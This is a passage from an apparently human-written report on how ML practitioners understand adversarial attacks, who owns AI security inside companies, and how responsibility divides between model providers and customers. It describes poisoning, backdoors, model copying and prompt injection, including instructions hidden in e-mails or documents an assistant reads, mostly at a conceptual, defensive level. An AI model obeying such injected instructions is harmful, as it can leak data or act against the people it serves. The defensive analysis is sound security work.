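Such misunderstandings also arose while the interviewers were explaining AML with a definition and several examples, and clearing them up took a detailed discussion. So a page on AML in a company's security guidelines is unlikely to be enough.

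### Attacks on models and security in general

In an earlier study, *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency to think of attacks on models as break-ins. They interviewed 15 practitioners for about 40 minutes each and asked them to draw their ML project and mark where it might be attacked. Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so all the participants came from European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Nine of the 14 who gave their education had a PhD. The researchers date the interviews to 2019 but also say the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to work remotely, so the real date must be later.

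One participant started by discussing evasion but ended up talking about the keys an attacker would need to get into the system. Another thought that membership inference required logging in to the company's computers. A third said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although the data came from users. A fourth associated the word "backdoor" with malicious Python modules, the packages of ready-made code that programmers import.

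The participants made some distinction between conventional security threats and threats to models. Eleven mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but the two came up together only twice. Participants also assumed that conventional threats were real, whereas seven of the 15 doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability to attack a model. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the model.

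Some of this mixing is reasonable. The participant who worried about malicious modules misunderstood the question but identified a real supply-chain danger. Doubts about attackers' motives may also reflect experience. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that their participants were unconcerned because harmful attacks were still rare. If so, busy people may be right to spend their time learning something else. One participant, from a cybersecurity company, had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems, though those criminals had probably never heard of AML.

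The confusion does more harm when it leads people to misjudge how well they are protected. In eight interviews, participants mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, such as human review or retraining, but had often introduced them for other reasons. A company that does not realise its human reviewers also catch poisoned data may replace them to save money.

### Single models and whole workflows

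Academic papers on AML usually study one model in isolation, but 11 of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described their project as a sequence of steps. Six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines within their project, and five placed the model inside a wider system. In one company, each model passed its output to the next.

A hypothetical insurer uses two models. The first estimates repair costs from a photograph of a damaged car. The second compares this estimate with the amount claimed and sends suspicious claims to a human. A claimant cannot query the second model and may not know that it exists. But by altering the photograph, the claimant can make the first model's estimate match an inflated claim, so the second model lets it through. Testing only the second model would not reveal the problem, because both figures look ordinary. If a garage has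 to inspect every car before the insurer pays, testing only the first model could exaggerate the danger.

A security review should therefore start with the route that data takes through the workflow. At each step, the people responsible would record where the data comes from, who could change it, who sees the output and what happens next. They could then trace each type of attack from where it enters to where it causes damage, and test the whole chain as well as each model. Bieringer and colleagues also conclude that everyone who works on an ML product needs to be able to recognise the relevant attacks and feasible defences. Because practitioners mix AML with conventional security, the researchers suggest that tools should either require a separate audit for each or protect against both kinds of attack.

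A broad view of threats can also be too vague to help. When the interviewers asked one participant for a specific threat, the participant said threats were everywhere, internal and external. Asking "who can change this file before we train on it?" is more likely to get a usable answer.

Company size may also partly explain the finding. An employee of a 30-person start-up can often see the whole workflow, whereas many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know what other teams did with the data. In a large company, perhaps no one person can draw the diagram, so several teams would have to contribute to the review.

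### How many have heard of the attacks?

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an online questionnaire, which supplement the interviews' explanations with numbers. Between July and October 2020, 1,471 people opened the link and 94 completed the questionnaire. The researchers then removed the students, leaving 83 participants. Of the later papers that cite the study, Grosse and colleagues give the correct sample size, but Kakkad and colleagues mistakenly describe interviews with 72 participants.

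The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation, and 24% of participants had never heard of any of them. The share is probably higher among practitioners in general, because the survey was unpaid and its introduction said it was about security and privacy, so people with no interest in the subject had little reason to finish it. Mink and colleagues, who paid their participants and concealed the topic, found that nearly half did not know about AML, although their question was different.

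Boenisch and colleagues also calculated an awareness score from participants' familiarity with attacks and defences. The least aware participant scored 0, the most aware scored 1, and the median was 0.39. The researchers describe awareness as relatively low, but the score only compares participants with one another, so the least aware would have scored 0 even if all 83 had been experts.

The score is more useful for comparing groups:

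| Factor | Did awareness differ? |
|---|---|
| Years of work with machine learning | Yes, it rose with experience (correlation 0.36, p = 0.005) |
| Building custom models or ML tools, as opposed to only applying existing ones | Yes, it was higher among builders (p = 0.018) |
| Level of degree | No clear difference (p = 0.83) |
| Size of company | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |
| How important the participant considered the security of models | No clear link (p = 0.62) |

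Persuading staff that security is important may not solve the problem. Almost two-thirds of the participants already thought it important or very important, and they knew no more about it than the rest (last row). The link with experience is modest, with a correlation of 0.36, so years of work account for about 13% of the variation in participants' ranking.

### Does training help?

Teaching practitioners about AML is the obvious remedy, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Only 30% of the people Boenisch and colleagues surveyed had learned about the security and privacy of machine learning at university, compared with 73% through practice and 67% through self-study. Those who had used more sources tended to be more aware. This does not prove that the sources raised their awareness, because people interested in the subject will both seek out more sources and remember more.

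The few interviewees who had studied AML had learned little they could use. In Mink and colleagues' study, all three who had taken university courses covering it knew of at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Two of those courses consisted mostly of reading papers. The participant who expected a poisoner to break through Google's infrastructure had rated their knowledge of AML as high. Another, who reported no training in security or AML, correctly explained to Bieringer and colleagues that somebody could copy the model by submitting 100,000 images and collecting the results.

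Grosse and colleagues found in a 2022 survey that prior knowledge of ML security influenced how people perceived threats. Perceiving a threat is only a first step towards dealing with it, and the survey included no training, so it cannot show what a course would achieve.

Kakkad and colleagues studied education more directly. They report that among the 12 professionals they surveyed, concern about AML was linked to experience in security, education in security and education in privacy, but not to experience in privacy. Their text and summary table agree on privacy, but the counts they publish for individual answers do not support any of the three links.

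The paper identifies the measure of concern as question 13, which as printed asks whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. The answers match a different question, about how relevant security is to machine learning:

| Participants | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With security education (7) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Without security education (5) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
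| With privacy education (5) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Without privacy education (7) | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In both comparisons, people without the education were more likely to call security extremely relevant. If anything, this is evidence against the conclusion that education raises concern.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples. It holds the row and column totals fixed and calculates how likely each possible table would be if education made no difference. For privacy education, the probability of the observed table is

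(4! × 7! × 1! × 5! × 7!) / (12! × 1! × 3! × 1! × 3! × 4! × 0!) ≈ 0.18,

where the top line contains the column and row totals and the bottom line contains the total number of participants and the six counts. Kakkad and colleagues write out the same formula but give the result as 0.001. They also stop too early, because a p-value has to include every table that is no more likely than the observed one. With those added, it is 0.73 for privacy education, 0.07 for security education and 0.80 for experience in security, all above the usual threshold of 0.05.

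Even without these errors, a survey of 12 people could detect only a very large difference. Five of the 12 said they had met a security problem in an ML project. If the 12 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 72%. A survey this small can show that some experiences and opinions exist, and its open answers can suggest questions for a larger study.

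In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a player manipulates a system until it reveals hidden text. In the first, students had to type sentences into a model that retrained on them, until it was at least 80% confident in all six test cases. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misidentify a popular cookie. They had 15 minutes for each exercise. Twelve students solved the first, which did not require an attack, and none solved the second.

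Afterwards, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. The reported comparison covers only opinions, so it does not show whether the students became better at recognising or preventing a poisoning attack. There was also no control group. Most of the students specialised in information security and nearly all had played capture-the-flag before, so data scientists might respond differently.

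Experiments with ordinary programmers provide stronger evidence. Acar and colleagues, cited by Mink and colleagues, found that Android developers who could consult only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. Naiakshina and colleagues, cited by Boenisch and colleagues, found that computer science students used noticeably more security measures only when the task explicitly asked for them. Knowing about security practices did not guarantee that the students wrote secure software. If the same is true of AML, better teaching material would help, but projects would also need to require practitioners to use what they have learned.

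### Developers of language-model products

Many developers now build products on language models that another company trained. The attack they most need to understand is prompt injection, but studies of how well they understand it are hard to find. The closest recent work, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), reports interviews with 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, about using language models in their own work. These specialists probably know more about attacks than the average product developer, so their answers are weak evidence of what developers know. Research on such specialists has also only begun to cover generative AI. Of the six earlier studies that the paper compares with its own, two covered it, each within a single organisation.

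Developers can now find warnings more easily than the practitioners in the earlier interviews could. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that lists common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first in its 2023, 2025 and 2026 lists for language-model applications. *SoK* (2026) cites the 2023 and 2026 lists. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Microsoft's security response team counts indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in outside material, among the most common techniques in real incidents.

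A developer who follows these sources will have heard of prompt injection but may still misunderstand it, like the engineer who had heard of adversarial examples but thought they required access to the backend. The name is misleading because it resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so a developer who expects an equally dependable fix will trust the product's filter too much. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in the title of a December 2025 blog post that prompt injection is not SQL injection and may be worse.

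According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Microsoft advises isolating untrusted inputs, using fixed rules to block routes through which data could leave, and combining several layers of protection. Developers can follow this advice only if they recognise that an incoming e-mail or bug report is untrusted even when it reaches the model through the company's own software.

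Informal testing may work better for chatbots than for predictive models, because a colleague offered a treat for breaking one can type a prompt injection in plain English, without calculating changes to pixels. To find an indirect injection, the colleague would also have to think of hiding instructions in a document that the model will later read.

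## Who inside the company is responsible for the security of a model?

Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed reported having a dedicated AML team. One data scientist said no particular person was responsible for security. Another, with eight years of experience, said nobody cared about protecting models at the companies where they had worked.

When the interviewers turned to defences, several participants said somebody else was responsible. An engineer with 14 years of experience called security the security programmer's job. A data scientist mentioned web developers, an analyst in government finance mentioned "the security guys or the IT guys", and a software engineer thought the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. Participants named these roles whether or not the people in them knew anything about machine learning.

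Yet the software engineer who named the owner had also removed private information from a dataset without being asked. A few others said they cared personally or mentioned a code of honour, while some did only what company rules required. People can evidently do security work without being responsible for it, but a company that relies on them loses that protection when they leave.

The teams also knew little about one another's work. Data scientists were unsure how the company had gathered its data or whether the data engineers had secured it, and a data engineer did not know what the data scientists would build. Several participants nevertheless treated the data as internal and therefore safe. The bank manager who trusted the security team to stop any attack had never worked on a project with that team.

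This isolation matters because an attack can enter through one team's work and cause harm in another's. A backdoor usually enters during data collection. Only the data engineers or data scientists can remove it before release, but its effects appear in the running model, which other people look after. Freelancers may see less of a company's organisation than permanent staff do, so some of the arrangements that Mink and colleagues' participants thought were missing may have existed without their knowledge.

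### Five ways to assign the work

A company has to settle who decides what protection a model needs, who provides it, and who accepts the remaining risk. Accepting the risk means deciding, on the company's behalf, to release the model even though it could still fail, and answering for the consequences. The table shows five common arrangements in their simplest form, though companies often combine them.

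| Arrangement | Who decides | Who does the work | Who accepts the remaining risk | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central security team | Head of security | Security staff review the model, and the ML team fixes it | Product owner, or the head of security if they can block a release | Reviewers come late and do not know the data |
| Specialists in ML teams | The specialist and the team's manager | Mostly the specialist | Product owner | There are too few specialists, and colleagues leave security to them |
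| Security champions | The team's manager, on the champion's advice | The champion and the rest of the team | Product owner | Champions lack time, training or authority |
| Platform team with secure defaults | Platform team | Platform team, once for all models | Whoever switches a default off; otherwise often nobody | Defaults miss faults in one model's data |
| AI governance committee | The committee | Teams that the committee does not manage | The committee's chair or an executive | The policy never reaches the pipeline |

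Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, product teams wrote their own threat models and corrected their own code, while a central group gave advice and outsiders did the final review. Outside reviewers can be frank because they do not have to meet the product's deadline, but they can also be a nuisance. *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions* (Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, 2019), written for the industry group SAFECode, quotes a product manager who compares security staff to helicopter parents who fly in, tell everybody to work differently and leave the team to sort out whatever they have forbidden. Beckers worked at Siemens and Martin at Boeing.

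A security team that works apart from the developers is at a greater disadvantage in machine learning, because the fault may be in data it cannot judge, as in the gift-card example. Placing security staff inside development teams brings them closer to that data. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) draws on practitioner webinars on how developers and security staff work together. One webinar presented mixed teams as a remedy for what the paper calls the shared ownership problem, in which developers do not want to own security and nobody is sure who does. But most companies do not have enough security specialists. OWASP's *Security Champions* describes a company that could not put a specialist in each of its more than 15 development teams.

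Few people understand both security and machine learning. For companies that cannot afford to hire one, Mink and colleagues suggest that one member of the security team should know more about machine learning than the rest. This person could at least handle simple measures, such as removing sensitive records from training data. The researchers also cite studies of ordinary software in which developers relied on the designated expert and stopped thinking of security as their own responsibility. An embedded specialist who reports to the product's manager may also find it hard to argue for a delay.

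A security champion is a member of the development team who promotes security there without being a security specialist. In OWASP's *Security Champions Playbook*, champions help decide when to call in the security team. MaibornWolff, a software company, writes in *Security Champions* that its new champions start with a few measures and add more each sprint, the short period in which a team plans and completes a batch of work.

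Champions may cost less than specialists, but the role takes time from their other work. The software company Sage has enrolled more than 200 champions, according to Secure Code Warrior, which sells training to Sage. If each spends 10% of their time, or 3.5 hours a week, on building skills, Sage gives up 700 working hours a week, equal to 20 full-time jobs.

A platform team can build a protection once, into tools that every ML team already uses. For example, it might limit the number of queries a client can send or log who changed each label. Many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed would have welcomed this and said they would look for defences in their usual programming libraries or cloud services, although none knew of any. But a platform team cannot set a default that recognises a fraudulent gift-card purchase, so somebody who knows the business still has to check the labels.

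Developers of language-model products sometimes lack such defaults and improvise. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), they often use vaguely worded prompts to leave security to the model, or they leave it to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. Writing "do not reveal confidential data" into a prompt does not make anyone responsible for protecting the data.

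An AI governance committee brings together executives from departments such as law, security, data and the business. It can settle disputes between them and stop a project that its own manager would have released. Its weakness is that it is far removed from the people who have to carry out its decisions. Keith Bloomfield-DeWeese, quoted in ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), writes that many companies have principles for AI but struggle to turn them into workflows and controls. ISACA is a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. SANS (2026), which trains security staff, similarly reports that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, while practitioners disagreed. SANS recommends review steps, approvals and records that team members can point to.

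A committee can also share responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible. Deloitte advises companies to name an owner for each risk and to state who may decide what, including for risks outside the security department.

The evidence that governance helps is weak. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) found that organisations with mature governance reported more progress in deploying and securing AI. The survey covered 300 IT and security professionals, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Strong AI governance drives faster secure adoption* (2025). Google, which sells AI services to companies, commissioned the survey. A company that has worked on AI for years will probably have more rules and more systems in use, even if the rules contributed nothing.

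### Who would have checked the gift-card labels?

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it can write down who is responsible for each check. The table below lists these responsibilities for the invented payments company, whose dishonest annotator labelled all 300 fraudulent gift-card purchases from new accounts as legitimate. "Accountable" means that one person answers for the result and has the authority to stop the data or the model from going further. A "group" is a set of payments with the same merchant type and account age.

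| Stage | Check | Who performs it | Who is accountable | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Label a sample from each group a second time | Fraud investigators | Product owner | Data engineers; also the security team if one annotator made most of the errors |
| Delivery of the data | Compare the fraud labels in each group with last quarter's | Data engineers | Lead data engineer | Data scientists and fraud investigators |
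| Training and testing | Test the detector on payments that the investigators labelled | Data scientists | Lead data scientist | Product owner |
| Release | Confirm the earlier checks and list known weaknesses | ML engineers | Product owner, who accepts the remaining risk | Security team and fraud investigators |
| Operation | Compare approved payments with customers' disputes, group by group | Fraud investigators | Head of fraud investigation | Data scientists and security team |
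| Investigation | Match disputed payments with the log of who labelled them | Security team | Head of security | Product owner and the contractor's manager |

The comparison with last quarter would probably have exposed the annotator. Labelled fraud barely changed across the file, but among gift-card purchases from new accounts it fell to zero. If the previous quarter had a few hundred such frauds, the drop would be obvious to anybody who looked at that group. Data engineers can produce the figures but need fraud investigators to tell them which groups matter and whether a sudden improvement is believable.

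The second labelling also depends on choosing the right groups. If the investigators draw 1,000 payments at random from the file of one million, their chance of including at least one of the 300 false labels is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Now suppose that the file contains 3,000 gift-card purchases from new accounts, so that one in ten has a false label. A sample of just 50 from this group would include at least one false label with a probability of

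1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

The smaller sample works much better because somebody knew where fraud was likely. This is a reason to give the task to fraud investigators instead of data engineers, and to make the product owner accountable for it, since the investigators will need time away from their other cases.

The table also makes the security team responsible for matching disputed payments with the people who labelled them. The original attack was so hard to investigate because no one had this responsibility.

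A more patient annotator could still do damage. If they mislabel only half of the 300 frauds, the fall from last quarter could look like chance or a real improvement. The second labelling would still find at least one false label 92% of the time, but one error in 50 looks like an honest mistake. If the annotator has been mislabelling payments since the company's first model, last quarter's figures are wrong too. The investigators may also make the same error if a customer has not yet noticed the fraud.

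Another weakness is that the product owner is responsible for the labelling check and also decides on the release. A product owner under pressure to release the detector may accept a small sample or a weak explanation. The company could let the head of security object and send the dispute to a committee. The table also covers only one attack. None of its checks would detect someone copying the detector by querying it, so the company would need to work through the other attacks in the same way.

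Experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues support assigning security tasks explicitly. *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) reports that students, freelancers and professionals wrote code for storing passwords in these experiments, and that asking for security raised the odds of a secure solution by a factor of up to 30. If one developer in 11 would have written secure code unprompted (odds of 1 to 10), odds 30 times higher would mean three in four (3 to 1). Freelancers who believed they were writing software for real use were more than three times as likely to deliver a secure solution when the client asked for one.

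The request also had a considerably larger effect than the programming library the developers used, so a platform team should not expect a secure tool to be enough if each ML team can choose whether to use it. Ryan and colleagues point out that the experiments took place in contrived settings, without the support or pressures of a real team. Password storage also has well-known solutions. A data scientist told to "make the model secure" may not know where to start, whereas a team can act on "have the investigators label 50 payments from each group".

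### Do security champions work?

Mink and colleagues recommend security champions for ML teams. They cite research on ordinary software in which champions made developers more aware of security, improved communication with security staff and led teams to adopt more protections. Studies of particular companies are less encouraging.

In *Security Champions Without Support*, Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023) followed the appointment of security champions in the five development teams of a large e-commerce company. They scored each team with OWASP SAMM, which measures adoption of recommended security practices, and conducted 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between teams. The champions differed in knowledge and in how seriously they took the role, but they agreed that neither management nor the company's security experts supported them enough. The researchers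 concluded that appointing individuals is not enough without resources and a commitment from the whole organisation.

It is hard to tell how much of the variation came from the champions, because there were only five teams, all in one company. A team that already cared about security might have produced both a keen champion and a high score. The complaint about support is more convincing because champions who disagreed about much else shared it.

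Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 73 security champions and interviewed 11 people at Visma, a large Norwegian software company, for *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*. Volunteers and appointees had noticeably different motives and described different tasks, so a company's count of its champions may include people who do different jobs. The researchers also found problems with introducing champions to the role, training them and keeping in touch with them. They say that knowledge of how effective champions are is limited, and a survey of champions about their own activities cannot show whether their teams produce safer software.

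*Enabling Security Champions* (Opdenbusch, 2025) describes an attempt to improve a company's existing programme. The champions met every two weeks, mostly to listen to speakers, and asked few questions. After collecting their feedback, the researchers helped them agree on a goal and held a five-day workshop on writing secure code. The champions then split into small groups that worked on their own projects and reported back every four weeks. Opdenbusch recommends this format but presented no figures on whether the software became more secure.

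Some programmes fail before anyone can measure their effect. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes a company that set one up mainly to show stakeholders progress. It gave employees the title of champion but no training, budget or time, and never made clear what it expected of them. Programmes can also fail when champions have too much to do. The research and advisory firm Forrester warns in *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* that vague duties tend to grow until they crowd out the champion's main job. It recommends agreeing on a narrow set of tasks and a fixed amount of time, and letting champions who have lost interest step down.

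Ryan and colleagues' survey gives some broader support to the point about resources. Its 962 respondents, who answered before February 2022, stated which of 12 common security activities took place where they worked. Those whose workplaces gave security time, support and a clear priority reported more of these activities. They also took more interest in writing secure code, enjoyed it more and thought they knew more about it. Respondents who were free to introduce tools or raise concerns also reported more security activities, but not greater interest, knowledge or enjoyment. These are correlations, and developers already interested in security may seek out employers who take it seriously. Still, they are a reason to doubt that giving someone permission to promote security is enough.

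No published study appears to have tested champions in ML teams. Mink and colleagues recommend them but warn that a champion may lack the expertise or resources to implement a defence. They also note that many ordinary developers already knew about software vulnerabilities and how to fix them, whereas most of their participants failed to understand at least one basic concept of AML. A champion in an ML team might therefore have to learn AML first and then teach it from the beginning, while a champion for ordinary software can remind colleagues of what they already partly know.

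Isolation between teams would also limit an ML champion. A data scientist who is the modelling team's champion still does not see how a contractor labels the payments, so the company might need another champion among the data engineers and a regular meeting between the two. To test fairly whether champions help, a company could assign them to randomly chosen ML teams, then give all the teams a data file with planted errors and see which teams find them.

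### Surveys of who owns AI security

Acuvity and ISACA have each published a large survey on who is in charge. Acuvity, which sells AI security software, published its survey in 2025, and Security Magazine and Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report* both carried the results. ISACA's 2026 poll had more than 3,400 respondents from IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. The chief information officer (CIO) runs a company's IT, and the chief information security officer (CISO) heads its security.

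| Role | Leads AI security (Acuvity, 2025) | Bears ultimate responsibility for AI (ISACA, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Board or executives | Not reported | 28% |
| CIO, or in ISACA's poll CIO or chief technology officer | 29% | 18% |
| Chief data officer | 17% | Not reported |
| Infrastructure teams | 15% | Not reported |
| CISO | 14.5% | 13% |
| Respondent does not know | Not reported | 20% |

The two columns measure different things, so the surveys do not contradict each other. A CIO can lead the work on AI security while the board remains responsible for any harm. No role received a majority in either survey, and few respondents named the CISO. Acuvity points out that the CISO usually leads in other areas of security.

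IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), by contrast, describes CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance across their organisations. IANS advises security executives and cites its own polling of them. CISOs may well be taking on more work without having the final say. Deloitte similarly describes a role that has to deal with decisions and departments the CISO does not control.

Other people may still hold the security team responsible when something goes wrong. For its *State of AI Security Development 2026*, Aikido, which sells security tools to developers, asked who would be held accountable if a flaw in AI-written code caused a security incident. Respondents could select more than one answer, and 53% chose the security team. The question did not cover attacks on models.

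The most dramatic figure comes from HiddenLayer's March 2026 survey, in which 73% of respondents described internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. The company's press release refers to 250 IT and security leaders, while its web page for the same report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026*, refers to more than 500 security professionals. This discrepancy leaves doubt about who answered, though it would hardly affect the margin of error, which for a random sample would be about 5.5 percentage points with 250 people and four with 500. "Conflict" could cover anything from a polite disagreement to a dispute that stops work. HiddenLayer also has a commercial reason to report disorder among its potential customers.

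ISACA has a smaller commercial interest in which role comes first, although it sells training and certificates in governance. Its sample is large but consists of people who audit, govern and protect systems, and the other surveys also concentrated on IT and security staff or their leaders. A data scientist might give a different answer from the CISO in the same company, as the disagreement between leaders and practitioners in the SANS survey suggests. The questions are also broad. "AI security" can include an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot, and a company may have someone responsible for that problem but nobody responsible for the labels in its fraud data.

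The surveys therefore support only the conclusion that companies have not settled on one role to be responsible for AI security, and that many people who should know who is responsible do not. The surveys cannot show whether the confusion Mink and colleagues found among model builders has become more or less common since 2023.

Without a clear owner, a company can be slow to stop a model in an emergency. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought it would take an hour or less. Stopping a fraud detector means either letting payments through unchecked or blocking customers, so the engineer on duty will hesitate unless somebody has decided in advance who may give the order. Referring the decision to the board may not help, since only 38% of respondents in ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* were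 confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its action against them.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when the model comes from another company. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked who would be responsible for a language model's mistake in a security operations centre, and whether it would be the vendor. The manager also asked how a customer would react if told that criminals had encrypted their data because of a language model's error.

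## How is responsibility divided between a company and its suppliers?

Few companies make every part of a model themselves. Some pay to send queries to a model on a supplier's servers, while others download one. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counts more than 2.9 million models on the public repository Hugging Face. Users added about 1.1 million of them in 2025, up from about 100,000 in 2022.

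A company that buys a model usually cannot inspect the training data, and it cannot correct the data and retrain the model. In the gift-card example, the payments company could at least match disputed payments with a log of who labelled them. If it had bought the detector, any such log would belong to the supplier.

Many companies assumed that their suppliers had dealt with attacks on models. Of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020, 16 built models with frameworks (software for training models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch), ten bought machine learning as a service, and two built everything from scratch. Many security analysts expected the frameworks to already resist attacks, perhaps because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released them. One respondent who bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms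 and platforms".

The engineers who write a framework do not choose a customer's training data, so the analysts' assumption about frameworks was mistaken. TensorFlow was also the only framework Siva Kumar and colleagues found that offered consolidated security guidance and links to tools for testing models against attacks. A company can more reasonably rely on a service provider that trained the model itself, if the provider has agreed to protect the model against the attack in question.

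### From cloud computing to AI

Companies faced the same question earlier with cloud computing. Under its shared responsibility model, the provider secures what it runs, such as buildings, hardware and networks, and the customer secures what it adds. A customer that rents only computing capacity (infrastructure as a service) has to secure nearly everything it installs. It has less to secure if it rents tools for building applications (platform as a service), and least if it subscribes to a finished application (software as a service). In 2023, the Cloud Security Alliance published a proposal to extend this model to generative AI.

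Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the machines it runs on. The application layer passes text to the model and connects it to data and other software. The usage layer covers what employees do with the product. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer generally has to secure it. A company that builds a chatbot on Microsoft's hosted models therefore takes on much of the application layer and shares responsibility with Microsoft for designing and tuning the model. Customers of any service have to set rules for their employees and control who has access.

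Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products, which it sells and which demand the least expertise. However, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards organisation OASIS Open, warns in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that customers of finished products have little insight into the model's behaviour and training data, and depend on the provider's safety systems.

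CoSAI's own model has five layers and a rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits how far the damage can spread.
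- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access, and responding to the incident.

One breach can therefore have four accountable parties, and a company that built its own chatbot would be two of them. Each party knows what it has to repair, but CoSAI's framework leaves it to law and contracts to determine who compensates the people whose data leaked.

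### Do providers agree about prompt injection?

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, takes a different view from CoSAI. Its *Prompt injection security* makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares the attack to SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure database but customers have to write programs that use it safely. Google's *Risks*, part of its Secure AI Framework, lists both model creators and the companies that build products on their models as able to mitigate prompt injection.

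The comparison with SQL injection does not justify AWS's position, because customers have no equally dependable fix for prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no product can fully remove the risk. AWS's advice to customers includes parameterised queries, the standard remedy for SQL injection, but a customer could follow all of the advice and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

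AWS has a stronger case because the customer decides what the model may read and do. David C places the most emphasis on fixed limits outside the model. To set them, he favours the simple rule that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail would then be unable to open the payroll file, whatever instructions the e-mail contained.

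Providers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to resist them and by offering filters. AWS calls its filters for prompt attacks an essential requirement for agents, but leaves customers to enable them. Google Cloud also offers a filter that customers can add. Even a good filter needs other protections behind it. If it blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 300 times would get through at least once with a probability of

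1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An attacker who learns from failures might need fewer attempts to succeed. Someone therefore has to watch for repeated failures, but the provider and the customer may each expect the other to do it.

### Who can prevent an attack, and who can only detect it?

The table applies Google's and CoSAI's assignments to three common cases. An open-weight model is one whose publisher lets others download its parameters.

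| Attack | Hosted model behind an interface | Downloaded open-weight model | Agent with access to company tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The provider can prevent it; the company can only test for its effects | The publisher can prevent it before release; the company can only test for its effects | Whoever trained the model can prevent it; the company can test the agent and limit the damage |
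| Prompt injection | Nobody can rule it out; both sides can make it harder and monitor for it, and the company can limit the damage | Nobody can rule it out; after release, only the company can filter, monitor and limit the damage | Nobody can rule it out; the company can limit the damage through permissions, and the supplier can provide controls and logs |
| Data leakage | The provider can protect its training data and stored queries; the company can withhold sensitive data | The publisher can protect its training data; the company has to protect the data it adds | The company can restrict what the agent reads and where it sends data; logs can only detect a leak |

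A buyer can sometimes detect poisoning in a hosted model without seeing the training data. Suppose the payments company bought its fraud detector and tested it on three confirmed gift-card frauds from new accounts. A detector that caught 90% of such frauds would miss all three only once in 1,000 tests, if the misses were independent. The poisoned detector would miss all three every time. But the company would have to think of testing that group, and this method would probably not find a backdoor triggered by a pattern only the attacker knows.

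The division changes if the company trains the hosted model further on its own data. Google lists poisoning as a risk that only model creators can mitigate, and its definition of a creator includes anyone who trains a model for their own use. The company then has to check the data it adds, but only the provider can check the original data.

A hosted model may leak its training data by repeating it, which the company cannot prevent if the provider supplied that data. The service may also expose the company's own queries. AWS's *Data protection* makes customers responsible for controlling their content and configuring the services they use. A customer can remove account numbers from a query before sending it, but cannot see what the provider's staff do with stored queries. Google notes that some applications keep queries and answers for further training, so a company should ask whether its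 provider does this.

A company that downloads a model can keep queries on its own machines, and if it protects the file, nobody can replace the model without its knowledge. However, CoSAI expects the company to build all the safeguards and monitoring itself, because the publisher never sees the running model. Signatures and scans can help establish that nobody altered the file and that it contains no known malware, but not that the training data was clean. Google warns that a backdoor built into the structure of a neural network can survive complete retraining.

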